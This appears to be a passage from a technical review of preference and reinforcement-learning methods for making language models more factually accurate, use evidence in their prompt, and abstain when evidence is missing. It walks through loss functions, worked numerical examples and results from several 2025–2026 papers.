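| DPO, both responses its own, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
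| DPO, retrieval-based preferred, its own rejected | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, training on more accurate preferred responses produced by far the least accurate model. It made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 before training, and fewer of them were correct. The model seems to have learned to give more detail without learning the underlying facts.

Lin and colleagues say that unfamiliar facts are the likely cause, but their experiment cannot separate that cause from others. In the last row, every preferred response came from one source and every rejected response from the other, so DPO could lower its loss by learning any consistent difference between the two, such as length or tone. A better experiment would use the same source for all responses and vary only whether the model already knew the facts.

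The model might not learn the details because of how the DPO loss weights each pair. A pair's weight in each update starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of one in a trillion. If training makes that response a million times likelier and the rejected one a million times less likely, the pair's weight falls to about 0.06. The pair then contributes little to further training, even though the preferred response still has a probability of only one in a million. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument about models that answer questions about images. Its method has GPT-4V correct the model's own responses with as few changes as possible, then fine-tunes the model on the corrections to make them more probable. When the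 model does not know a fact, though, this fine-tuning is supervised training on new knowledge, with the risks already described.

To keep to what the model could already write, Lin and colleagues' full method replaced human-written responses to factual requests with the model's own in supervised training. It then added preference pairs of the model's responses to those requests, ranked by the share of claims that retrieved text supported. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for the standard procedure, and was about as helpful. Some of the improvement came from the model saying less about obscure people. The pretrained model scored higher than both, at 53.1, when given five examples in its prompt.

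*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang et al., 2026) compared several training methods on short factual questions, using different facts for training and testing. Across three models and four sets of questions, DPO changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.0 percentage points. The largest drop was far smaller than the collapse in the biography experiment, but the comparison does not separate DPO results for known and unknown facts. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did much better, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 30% to 46% on the Natural Questions benchmark. Because the tested facts were not in the training data for these methods, this gain looks like improved recall of facts the model had already stored.

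The most useful training questions for reinforcement learning were those the model had answered wrongly in all 128 samples beforehand. Training on these alone produced 83% of the full improvement on average, while training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. In the supervised results, by contrast, unknown examples did the harm. The difference probably lies in where the answer text comes from. Supervised training makes the model imitate the right answer even when it has no trace of it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the right answer only once the model has produced it. On SimpleQA, no method meaningfully improved on the models' starting scores of 3.6% to 5.4%.

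### Writing known facts into the weights

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, successfully used DPO to insert facts deliberately. They trained base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, on question sets built from Wikidata. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the dataset, and the rejected answer was a wrong one that the model often gave to questions of that type, such as a famous composer's name for any question about who wrote a film score. Their loss combined DPO with ordinary next-token prediction on the correct answer.

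Training with both next-token prediction and DPO raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on PopQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, from 13.1% to 37.7%. Next-token training alone reached 30.0%, so it could account for about two thirds of the gain. DPO alone lowered accuracy to 9.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to DPO making wrong answers less likely without making very improbable right answers more likely. On a second set of Wikidata questions, DPO alone raised accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%, so its effect depends on the data.

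Wikidata's contributors supplied these facts, and training copied them into the weights. The paper describes training on the PopQA questions, repeated three times, and mentions no separate set of test facts, so the scores mainly measure how well the model stored the facts it was trained on.

Liu and colleagues argue that pretraining is the right time to teach a model new facts because models resist them after instruction training. Their results support this only modestly, since the base model gained 24.6 points on PopQA and the instruction-trained version gained 22.5. Side effects were small on most general benchmarks, but the score on one reasoning test fell from 71.8 to 66.1. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they did not test the model on held-out known facts, so it is unclear how many old facts the new ones displaced.

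### Testing whether a model knows a fact

Before training on a fact, a developer can sample the model's own answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did. If the target answer, 1987, appears often, the example will mostly strengthen knowledge the model already has. If it never appears, the developer can leave the example out, keep the council report in the prompt, or change the target answer to "I don't know". When Gekhman and colleagues made this last change for unknown examples, the fully trained model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Training past the validation peak did not reduce its accuracy.

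The check can miss facts that the model holds. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples. Yang and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning on other questions, a model correctly answered by default 6% to 13% of the test questions it had previously failed 128 times in a row. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but they reasonably conclude that 128 failures do not prove a fact is absent. The wording of the prompt matters too. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, they labelled as unknown more facts that the model could later recall.

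A model can also produce a correct answer without knowing it, as when it spreads its guesses over the library's ten possible years. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether the model knows the answer. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. They interpret this as latent memory, but it could as easily come from the common pattern of a province sharing its capital's name. One way to tell is to ask about other towns and count how often the model wrongly answers with the town's name followed by "Province".

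Long responses are harder to check, because someone has to split them into claims and match each one across differently worded samples. The check also requires the right answer. Without it, a developer can measure how consistently the model outputs 1985, which shows how confident the model is but not whether 1985 is correct.

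## Teaching a model to use evidence that is in the prompt

If the user pastes the council report into the prompt, the model can read the year 1987 there and needs no new fact. It may still answer 1985 because its weights make that year more likely. Preference training can make a model follow evidence in the prompt much more often, but an ordinary preference loss can also fall while the model ignores that evidence.

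### How the loss falls without the document

The prompt consists of a question $q$ and a piece of evidence $e$, such as a document or an image. For each pair of preferred and rejected responses, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The *margin* $\Delta(q,e)$ is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, with both $q$ and $e$ in the prompt.

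Suppose a developer collects questions about a thousand towns, each with a council report attached. A stronger model wrote all the preferred answers and began each one with "According to the report", while the rejected answers begin in other ways. Before training, every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The first updates make the model more likely to open with that phrase for all such prompts, which widens the margin on every pair regardless of the year in the report. Once the margin reaches 4, the loss is 0.02 and the pair's weight in each update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, so further updates do little to teach the model to use the reports. For a new town, the model may then write "According to the report, it reopened in 1985" when the report gives 1987.

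The opening phrase is a spurious feature, but the model can learn to ignore the report even without one. If "1987" is always the preferred answer to a particular question, the model can memorise the year. This can happen whenever the preferred response can be identified from its text alone.

Developers can close this loophole with pairs in which the preferred answer depends on the evidence. Suppose half the prompts contain the real report and half contain a copy altered to say 1985, and the preferred year changes to match. A policy that ignores the report favours 1987 equally in both cases, so a margin of $m$ on one pair becomes $-m$ on the other. The two losses add up to at least $2\log 2$, or 1.39, which is their total before training. A policy that uses the report can have a margin of 4 on both pairs, for a total loss of 0.04.

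In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built pairs like this for medical scans. They took a faulty report written by the model and searched the training data for another patient's scan that the report described correctly. The corrected report is preferred when the prompt contains the original scan, and the faulty report is preferred when the prompt contains the other patient's scan. The method needs a second piece of evidence that supports the rejected response, and such evidence is often hard to find.

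### Comparing strong and weak evidence

It is easier to damage the evidence than to find a replacement. A 2024 method called mDPO, designed for models that take images as well as text, adds a loss that compares the same response under the original image and a degraded one. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, give the comparison in this form, with $e'$ for the degraded evidence:

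$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q,e)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q,e')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q,e')}\right)$$

If training makes the response ten times more likely under both images, the two terms cancel and this loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if the response becomes more likely under the original image relative to the degraded one. But the policy can achieve this by making the response less likely under the degraded image, without using the original any better.

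Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, compare margins instead of single responses. They define the *contextual preference gain* as

$$G = \Delta(q,e) - \Delta(q,e')$$

This is how much the preferred response's advantage grows when the model has the full evidence. It also avoids a mathematical problem with mDPO. The term $\beta \log Z$ in DPO's reward cancels only between responses to the same prompt. The two sides of the mDPO comparison have different prompts, so their $Z$ terms don't cancel, but the loss omits them anyway. The loss can still be a useful penalty, but it doesn't follow from the reward model behind DPO.

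Their method, C²-DPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta(q,e)\big) \;-\; \lambda_c \log\sigma(G) \;-\; \lambda_u \log\sigma\big(\Delta(q,e')\big)$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are weights between 0.3 and 0.5. The last term keeps the preferred response ahead even under the degraded evidence. Without it, the policy could widen the gap by reversing its preference there, as these invented margins show.

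| Margin with full evidence | Margin with degraded evidence | First loss | Loss on the gain | Last loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The values are shown before weighting. The last row has the lowest total, with a clear preference under full evidence and a weaker one without it. The last term assumes that the preferred response is still better when evidence is missing. That is reasonable if only a caption has been removed and the image remains, but if the degraded prompt no longer contains the answer, the model should often abstain.

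### What contextual preference gain measures

Ko and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs that came with an image, a question and an accurate caption. They then removed the caption, kept the image, and measured the gain on 2,000 training examples. For DPO and two of its variants, the gains clustered near zero. Models with higher gains tended to invent fewer objects when describing images. The team concluded that standard preference training is "context-blind".

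That conclusion is a little too strong, because each margin is measured relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy favours the correct description by 20 to 1 with the caption and 2 to 1 without it, and training raises these odds to 200 to 1 and 20 to 1. Both margins grow equally, so the gain is zero, yet the caption still multiplies the odds by ten. A gain of zero means that training did not increase the model's use of the caption, but the model may already have been using it before training. The gain may also be zero because the caption repeats what the image already shows.

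The results on Object HalBench, a test of whether models describe objects that are not in the image, suggest that better training data accounted for most of the improvement over DPO without captions. The rate of responses with invented objects fell from 16.1% before training to 6.0% after DPO without captions. Adding captions to the training prompts, with the loss unchanged, reduced it to 2.5%, and C²-DPO reduced it to 1.6%. Both of the terms C²-DPO adds to the loss were necessary, since using either one alone raised the rate above 2.5%. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, the hallucination score fell from 39.9 to 17.5 with captions and to 16.1 with C²-DPO. When the team created the degraded prompt by removing the image instead of the caption, the AMBER score was 18.2, slightly worse than with captions alone.

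They also tried the method on a text-only model, where the degraded prompt was empty. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.1% to 25.9%. That benchmark measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, so it is weak evidence of whether the model follows a document.

### Making the evidence clearer

Zou and colleagues built on the observation that a model's attention often falls on the right part of an image even when its answer is wrong. When they used attention to magnify that region for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, its accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 49.3% to 58.1%.

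Their training method, OPPO, uses three versions of each image: one with the relevant region magnified ($v_+$), the original ($v_0$) and one blurred by random noise ($v_-$). Writing $\ell(v)$ for the preferred response's $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ given image $v$, the added loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(v_+) - \ell(v_0)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(v_0) - \ell(v_-)]\big)$$

The loss favours a response whose probability rises each time the image improves. The full method also uses ordinary DPO, gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two responses, and penalises drift from the reference policy at each token.

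Before training, 11.3% of LLaVA-NeXT's image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The rate was 9.0% after DPO, 8.7% after mDPO and 4.3% after OPPO. Without the three-image comparison, OPPO's rate was 9.0%, so the comparison accounts for much of the improvement. It is less clear that magnifying the right region matters as much, because shifting the magnified region at random still gave a rate of 7.5%, which is better than mDPO's. Gains were smaller on the stronger Qwen2.5-VL, where the rate fell from 40.7% to 38.5% with DPO and to 35.8% with OPPO.

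Training that reduced invented objects did not improve the models' use of images in general. All the preference methods lowered accuracy on KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 43.5% to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with mDPO and 31.6% with OPPO. The researchers suspect that training weakened the models' ability to follow the benchmark's long instructions.

### Nine recipes on prompts that contradict memory

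With text, researchers can test whether a model uses its prompt by including a statement that contradicts a fact the model can recall. Gupta and Gupta (2026) did this in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* with nine training recipes, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked the model to complete simple factual statements from the CounterFact dataset and kept the 1,089 that it completed correctly from memory. They then put a false version in front of each one, along the lines of "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Their main measure, the *update rate*, is the share of responses that followed the prompt, out of those that followed either the prompt or memory.

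Five of the recipes used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Three used supervised fine-tuning and one used DPO.

| Method | What training rewarded or imitated | Update rate on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 55.8% |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 56.9% |
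| GRPO | Correct answers, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5% |
| GRPO | Correct answers, with a reward for citations | 56.3% |
| GRPO | Correct answers, with a reward when the passage makes them likelier | 57.7% |
| GRPO | The prompt's answer, where it conflicts with memory | 56.6% |
| Supervised | Questions without conflicts | 58.3% |
| Supervised | A mix of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2% |
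| Supervised | 78% conflicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO | The passage's answer over the remembered one | 64.6% |

The DPO recipe followed Context-DPO, which Bi and colleagues introduced in 2025 together with ConFiQA, a dataset of questions about passages with altered facts. Gupta and Gupta trained on 4,500 ConFiQA pairs. On ConFiQA questions, the update rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%, and four other models of up to 7 billion parameters reached between 94% and 98%. The gain on CounterFact was only about 9 points. CounterFact prompts contain a single false sentence and no chat formatting, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to ConFiQA's passages and format.

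The 96.4% also excludes responses that followed neither source. On 137 ConFiQA questions that the starting model could answer from memory, the share of all responses that gave only the passage's answer rose from 46.7% to 75.9%, so about a quarter still did something else.

GRPO did improve what it rewarded. On HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied passages, training for correct answers raised the score for word overlap with the right answer from 44.2 to 56.3. Most of the GRPO recipes trained on ordinary questions, where following the passage rarely conflicts with giving the right answer, so there was little reason for the update rate to change. The researchers repeated two of these recipes with four random seeds each and found average gains of 0.6 and 1.7 points. Statistical tests put both effects below the 4.4 points by which supervised training on conflicts beat supervised training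 without them.

Gupta and Gupta also tested whether GRPO failed because the model rarely sampled the passage's answer during training. For 61% of the training questions, all eight samples earned the same reward, so GRPO had no above-average sample to reinforce. A short round of supervised training made the passage's answer appear more often and raised the update rate by 2.3 points. GRPO then added only 0.1 points, but about 62% of questions still had identical rewards, so this was a weak test. Other researchers have improved models' use of evidence with reinforcement learning that rewards it directly, and the audit's result does not extend to their methods.

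### Strengthening what the model could already do

To see what had changed inside the models, Gupta and Gupta first examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They disabled each of the 336 heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model in turn, measured how much this weakened its tendency to follow the prompt, and listed the eight heads with the largest effect. They repeated the search separately in six of the nine trained models. Each new list shared seven or eight heads with the starting model's list, but the top eight heads for recalling facts from memory shared none with it. Disabling the original eight heads reversed the model's preference on 84% of conflicting prompts but on less than 1% of recall questions.

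Next they tried to imitate training by editing the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the starting model's activations at one layer when it followed the prompt, and subtracted the average when it followed memory. Adding the resulting direction to the starting model's activations raised the share of responses that followed the passage from 46.7% to 56.9%, about 35% of DPO's gain on the same questions. A random direction of the same size had no such effect. A prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion and asked what that person thought did almost as well, at 55.5%.

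Subtracting the direction from the DPO model lowered its rate to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for a random direction. Part of this drop came from responses that followed neither source, which made up 41% of the total rather than 27%. The direction hardly changed during DPO training, even though most of the improvement came in the first fifth of the run.

These tests are consistent with the view that preference training reweights what a model can already do. The starting model could already give the answer found in an altered passage, and training made it do so more often. The researchers acknowledge three limits. "Pre-existing" means present in the instruction-tuned starting model, not necessarily in the pretrained one. A stable direction and a stable set of heads don't rule out new computation elsewhere in the network. The nine recipes differ in data and amount of training as well as in method,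 so the audit cannot show that DPO is better than GRPO in general.

Their scoring also relied on matching words. One of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, deliberately including many on which the word matching and a language-model judge disagreed. These labels agreed with the judge on 78% of the responses and with the word matching on 53%. DPO still increased the use of the passage when the judge did the scoring, from 46% to 70% of responses in a ConFiQA sample.

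DPO made some models worse at ordinary reading questions. The HotpotQA score was unchanged for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but fell from 56.6 to 53.6 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 9.5 points for a Llama model of similar size. HotpotQA also supplies the passages, so a model can become more likely to accept what a passage says while getting worse at finding the answer in one.

### When retrieved documents may be wrong

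A search tool can return documents that are wrong or irrelevant, so a model that uses one has to choose between the documents and its own memory. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, argue that standard DPO is poorly suited to teaching this choice. Suppose the model gives one answer, $y_m$, from memory, and another, $y_d$, after reading retrieved documents $R$. If each answer is scored with the prompt that produced it, the difference in reward is

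$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_d \mid x,R)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_d \mid x,R)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(x,R)}{Z(x)}$$

As in mDPO's comparison of two images, the $Z$ terms do not cancel, and they are infeasible to compute.

The proof applies only when the two answers have different prompts, so a developer can avoid the problem by putting the documents in the prompt for both. Yan and colleagues object that the remembered answer may then start out so unlikely that training cannot make it the more likely answer. For example, if the document's answer leads by 10 in log-probability and training can shift each answer by at most 4, the document's answer still leads by 2. This argument depends on the cap, which the KL penalty does not impose on individual responses. In the exact solution with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds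 by about 22,000, which is enough to close a gap of 10. So DPO may struggle to teach a model to reject bad documents, but the proof does not show that it must.

Their alternative, retrieval preference optimisation (RPO), scores both answers with the documents in the prompt and adds a term for the documents themselves:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\Delta(x,R) \pm \frac{\beta}{|R|}\log\frac{\pi(R \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R \mid x)}\right)$$

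Here $|R|$ is the length of the documents. The sign is positive when the document-based answer is correct and negative when the remembered answer is correct. Training therefore tends to raise the probability the model gives to the text of helpful documents and lower it for misleading ones. This step of the derivation is loose, because the extra term would cancel if the prompts for both answers contained the same documents.

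In tests with Llama 2 7B, accuracy on PopQA's obscure questions was 48.8% with retrieval alone, 53.6% after supervised training and DPO, and 55.8% with RPO in place of DPO. On TriviaQA the three figures were 52.5%, 51.7% and 57.6%. When every retrieved document for PopQA was wrong, accuracy was 18.6% without training, 19.3% with DPO and 23.5% with RPO. Training helped the model answer from memory, but for most of these questions it either had not memorised the correct answer or still followed the documents.

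### The risk of following false context

The passages that Gupta and Gupta used contradict facts the model had right, so a model with a perfect update rate would repeat every falsehood in them. Following the prompt is useful when it contains a recent correction to an old record, but dangerous when it contains a forged report or a user's mistake. This kind of training makes answers better supported by the prompt, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on how reliable the prompts are.

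Training a model to rely on evidence in the prompt can also make it less accurate, because that evidence may be misleading. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions, each in four versions: no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint, and irrelevant text. Misleading hints lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points across 23 models. Even GPT-5.5 fell from 96.0% to 86.1%.

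The team then trained two small models with DPO on misleading hints alone and compared this with their own method, SCOPE. SCOPE also uses DPO but spreads the preference pairs evenly across the four versions. The difference is clearest in the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
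| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |

After training on misleading hints alone, the model did about 14 points worse with a correct hint than with no hint. It seems to have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint suggested. The same training harmed Qwen3-4B much less, lowering its accuracy with correct hints from 98.1% to 95.4%. SCOPE avoided the loss on both models and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy with misleading hints from 62.5% to 80.7%. A simple warning in the prompt raised it to 80.2% without training, but slightly lowered accuracy on questions with no hint or a correct hint.

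SCOPE's training pairs rank the same correct response above the same wrong one in all four versions of a question, so the winner never depends on the hint and a policy can fit the labels without judging the hint. Sun and colleagues describe SCOPE as teaching a model when to trust its context, but this design suggests a more modest effect. Llama gained 9.0 points from correct hints before training and 8.0 afterwards, while its loss from misleading hints fell from 15.1 points to 8.9. After training, it seems to rely more on its own working while still taking some help from good hints.

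That works for a sum, because the model can solve the problem and compare its answer with the hint. But if the weights contain nothing about the library, the model has no answer of its own to compare with a forged council report that gives the year as 1985. It can reject the report only if something else in the prompt indicates that it is forged.

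## Teaching a model to abstain when the evidence is missing

Without evidence about the library, a model has at most a 10% chance of guessing the year correctly, but training can still change whether it guesses. Declining is better when errors do real harm. Examples of good answers don't teach a model to decline, so someone has to label abstention as the right response on prompts where the evidence is missing.

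### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is more than an abstention only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

At $k = 1$ the threshold is 50%. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. The threshold rises to 75% at $k = 3$ and 90% at $k = 9$. If errors carry no penalty, the same guess scores 0.1 points on average, and guessing beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

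Preference labels can favour guessing even more strongly. A labeller who cannot check the year and finds an abstention unhelpful will prefer the guess, however unlikely it is to be right. Abstentions became rarer in the library example because most labellers preferred an answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks have the same effect across the field. In their account, a model that saw an obscure person's birthday at most once in pretraining will often get it wrong if it always answers, because birthdays follow no pattern. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But most prominent benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains. The researchers propose adding an error penalty to existing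 benchmarks and stating it in the prompt. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points.

This proposal leaves some problems unsolved. A penalty sets how many points an error loses, but the model still has to judge how likely it is to make one. If it estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 10%, it will answer at $k = 3$ and lose 2.6 points on average. The right penalty also varies between users, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong quiz answer, and a company may worry about losing customers if its assistant often declines. Benchmark scores affect a model only indirectly, through developers' choices, so the training data still has to show the model when to abstain.

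### Three contexts for one question

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained models to answer only when the retrieved documents support an answer. Their method, RBA, gives the model each question in three versions. For the library, these could be:

- the council report alone, with the target answer "1987"
- the council report and a newspaper article about the flood that doesn't say when the library reopened, with the same target answer
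- the newspaper article alone, with the target "Insufficient information."

The second version stops the model from treating an unhelpful document as a reason to abstain. The third keeps the unhelpful document but removes the supporting evidence, so the model cannot use the question or that document alone to decide when to abstain.

RBA uses ordinary likelihood training, with no rejected responses and no reference policy. Write $C^+$, $C^\pm$ and $C^0$ for the three contexts in the order above, $g$ for the correct answer and $a_0$ for the abstention. The loss is

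$$-\log \pi(g \mid q, C^+) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi(g \mid q, C^\pm) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi(a_0 \mid q, C^0)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ in the main experiments.

Li and colleagues prove that training on answers alone does not determine how the model behaves when the context lacks support. Answer-only training drops the third term, the only one that involves $C^0$, so two models that agree on the first two contexts have the same loss whatever they do on the third. Suppose both give the correct year with probability 0.9 when the report is present, for a loss of 0.21. Without the report, one abstains with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. Including the third term adds 0.05 to the first model's loss and 2.30 to the second's.

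With all three terms, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the target response in each context. The proof assumes that the response to each context can be adjusted independently. In a real network the contexts share weights, so training on answers also changes how the model responds when support is missing, and in the experiments it led the models to answer in those cases too. The first part of the argument also applies to DPO, because if every preference pair comes with a supporting document, the loss contains no term for prompts that lack one.

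A second result links the loss to mistakes. The model makes a mistake in a context when it gives the wrong one of the two responses $g$ and $a_0$ at least as much probability as the right one. Each mistake adds at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the loss before weighting, so the total loss divided by 0.69 is an upper limit on the weighted number of mistakes. For the first model, whose total loss is 0.26, the limit is 0.38. A single mistake would count for at least 0.5, the smallest weight, so this model makes none on this question. The limit applies only to questions where the loss has been measured, so performance on new questions has to be tested in experiments.

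### What the matched contexts achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 sets of three contexts and tested it on 863 other questions from four datasets, each with and without supporting evidence. They counted any answer given without that evidence as a failure, even if it was correct. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Training | Correct answers with support | Answers given without support |
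|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 100% |
| None, with an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.13% | 100% |
| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| RBA with mismatched no-support contexts | 65.62% | 66.58% |
| RBA | 66.13% | 0% |

RBA stopped the model from answering without support and had almost no effect on its other answers. In a question-by-question comparison of the two methods, supported accuracy changed by an estimated −0.58 percentage points (95% interval −1.84 to 0.67). The pattern was the same with Llama and Mistral models. The paper's abstract reports a smaller reduction, of more than 60 points on three of the datasets, so the perfect score deserves some caution until other teams repeat the experiment.

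The row with mismatched contexts shows how specific the labels have to be. In that row, the abstention examples used documents retrieved for other questions. The model learned to abstain on some prompts, but it still answered two times in three when the documents were relevant to the question but lacked the answer. On TriviaQA, whose single-fact questions a model can often answer from memory, it answered 99.2% of the time. Instructing the model to abstain also failed on TriviaQA, where it answered 99.6% of the time, although the instruction kept the answer rate between 7% and 17% on the other three datasets.

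### Preference pairs that reject a lucky guess

Sun, Xie and colleagues introduced a preference-based alternative, Divide-Then-Align (DTA), in 2025. It sorts questions by whether the model's memory and the retrieved documents contain the answer, then builds different DPO pairs for each group. When Li and colleagues tested DTA, the model got only 33.7% of supported questions right and never abstained on unsupported ones.

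This is weak evidence against preference training. DTA is meant to answer from memory when the documents can't answer the question, and Li and colleagues count that as a mistake in their test. This difference cannot explain the whole result, because a working DTA model would still abstain when its memory failed too. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also tested DTA, using two models of about 8 billion parameters, which abstained on 48% and 60% of the questions that neither memory nor the documents could answer. The two studies used different data and tests, but the *ERA* results show that DPO pairs can teach at least some abstention.

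Shin and colleagues' own method, also called ERA, uses the same four groups. To test whether the model remembers an answer, they sample several responses without giving it documents and check how many are correct. They use GPT-4o to judge whether the documents support the answer. The pairs are as follows.

| Model's memory | Documents | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the answer | Have the answer | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
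| Has the answer | Lack it | The correct answer | Errors taken from the documents, "I don't know" |
| Lacks it | Have the answer | The correct answer | Errors made with or without the documents, "I don't know" |
| Lacks it | Lack it | "I don't know" | Errors, and the correct answer |

In the last row, "1987" is the rejected answer even though it is true. A model that guesses among ten years will sometimes say 1987, and rewarding those correct guesses would teach it to guess. The label is therefore based on the average score for guessing, which is −0.8 points at $k = 1$.

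ERA also gives some pairs more weight. Two small classifiers predict which of the four groups a question belongs to, one with the documents and one without. Each spreads its belief over the groups and sets some aside as uncertainty, written $u$. Let $s$ be a classifier's total belief in the two groups whose documents have the answer, and $n$ its belief in the other two. The weight on a pair is

$$w = 1 + \gamma\,\kappa\,(1-u_{\text{doc}}), \qquad \kappa = s_{\text{mem}}\,n_{\text{doc}} + n_{\text{mem}}\,s_{\text{doc}}$$

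where "doc" marks the classifier that sees the documents, "mem" the one that doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the effect. Shin and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a measure of conflict between memory and documents. That reading is doubtful, because both classifiers are predicting whether the documents contain the answer, and one of them has to do so without seeing any. A high $\kappa$ may simply mean that the search went better or worse than the question suggested. Removing the memory classifier did make abstention worse in their tests, so it seems to be useful for some reason.

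With ERA instead of DTA, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 54% of answerable questions, up from 49%, and correctly abstained on 76% of unanswerable ones, up from 60%. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 62% of answerable questions, up from 44%, but correctly abstained on 41% of unanswerable ones, down from 48%. The paper's combined score rose by 0.08 on both models, so Qwen's drop in correct abstentions is not visible in it.

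### Rewarding the decision to answer

Reinforcement learning can reward the decision to answer or abstain separately from the answer itself. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples with search results from several retrievers and removes the supporting passages from about half of the examples. The model must first choose between two response formats. In one, it quotes the evidence and answers from it. In the other, it warns that the evidence is insufficient and may then answer from memory, but that answer earns no reward.

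A valid format earns 0.5 points and the correct choice of format earns another 1. If the model correctly chooses to answer, it earns a further reward for how closely its quotation and answer match the references. Suppose this further reward averages $c$, and the model thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability $s$. Answering then earns $0.5 + s(1+c)$ on average and abstaining earns $0.5 + (1-s)$, so answering pays when

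$$s > \frac{1}{2+c}$$

If $c$ is 1, the model should answer whenever the probability that the evidence is sufficient is above one in three. An error penalty of $k = 0.5$ gives the same threshold. The extra reward for a good answer therefore makes the model more likely to answer, even though the reward's stated purpose is to make answers more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues tested two models on HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. They used a language model to score the answers and refusals.

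| Model and test | Correct answers, before → after | Correct refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

In the first three rows, the model got much better at one task with little or no loss on the other. In the last row, it went from refusing too often to answering too often. The low threshold may have contributed to this, but the team ran each experiment only once, so chance could also explain part of it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave the Llama model similar results on HotpotQA, with 87.5% correct answers and 50.5% correct refusals, so reinforcement learning had no clear advantage there.

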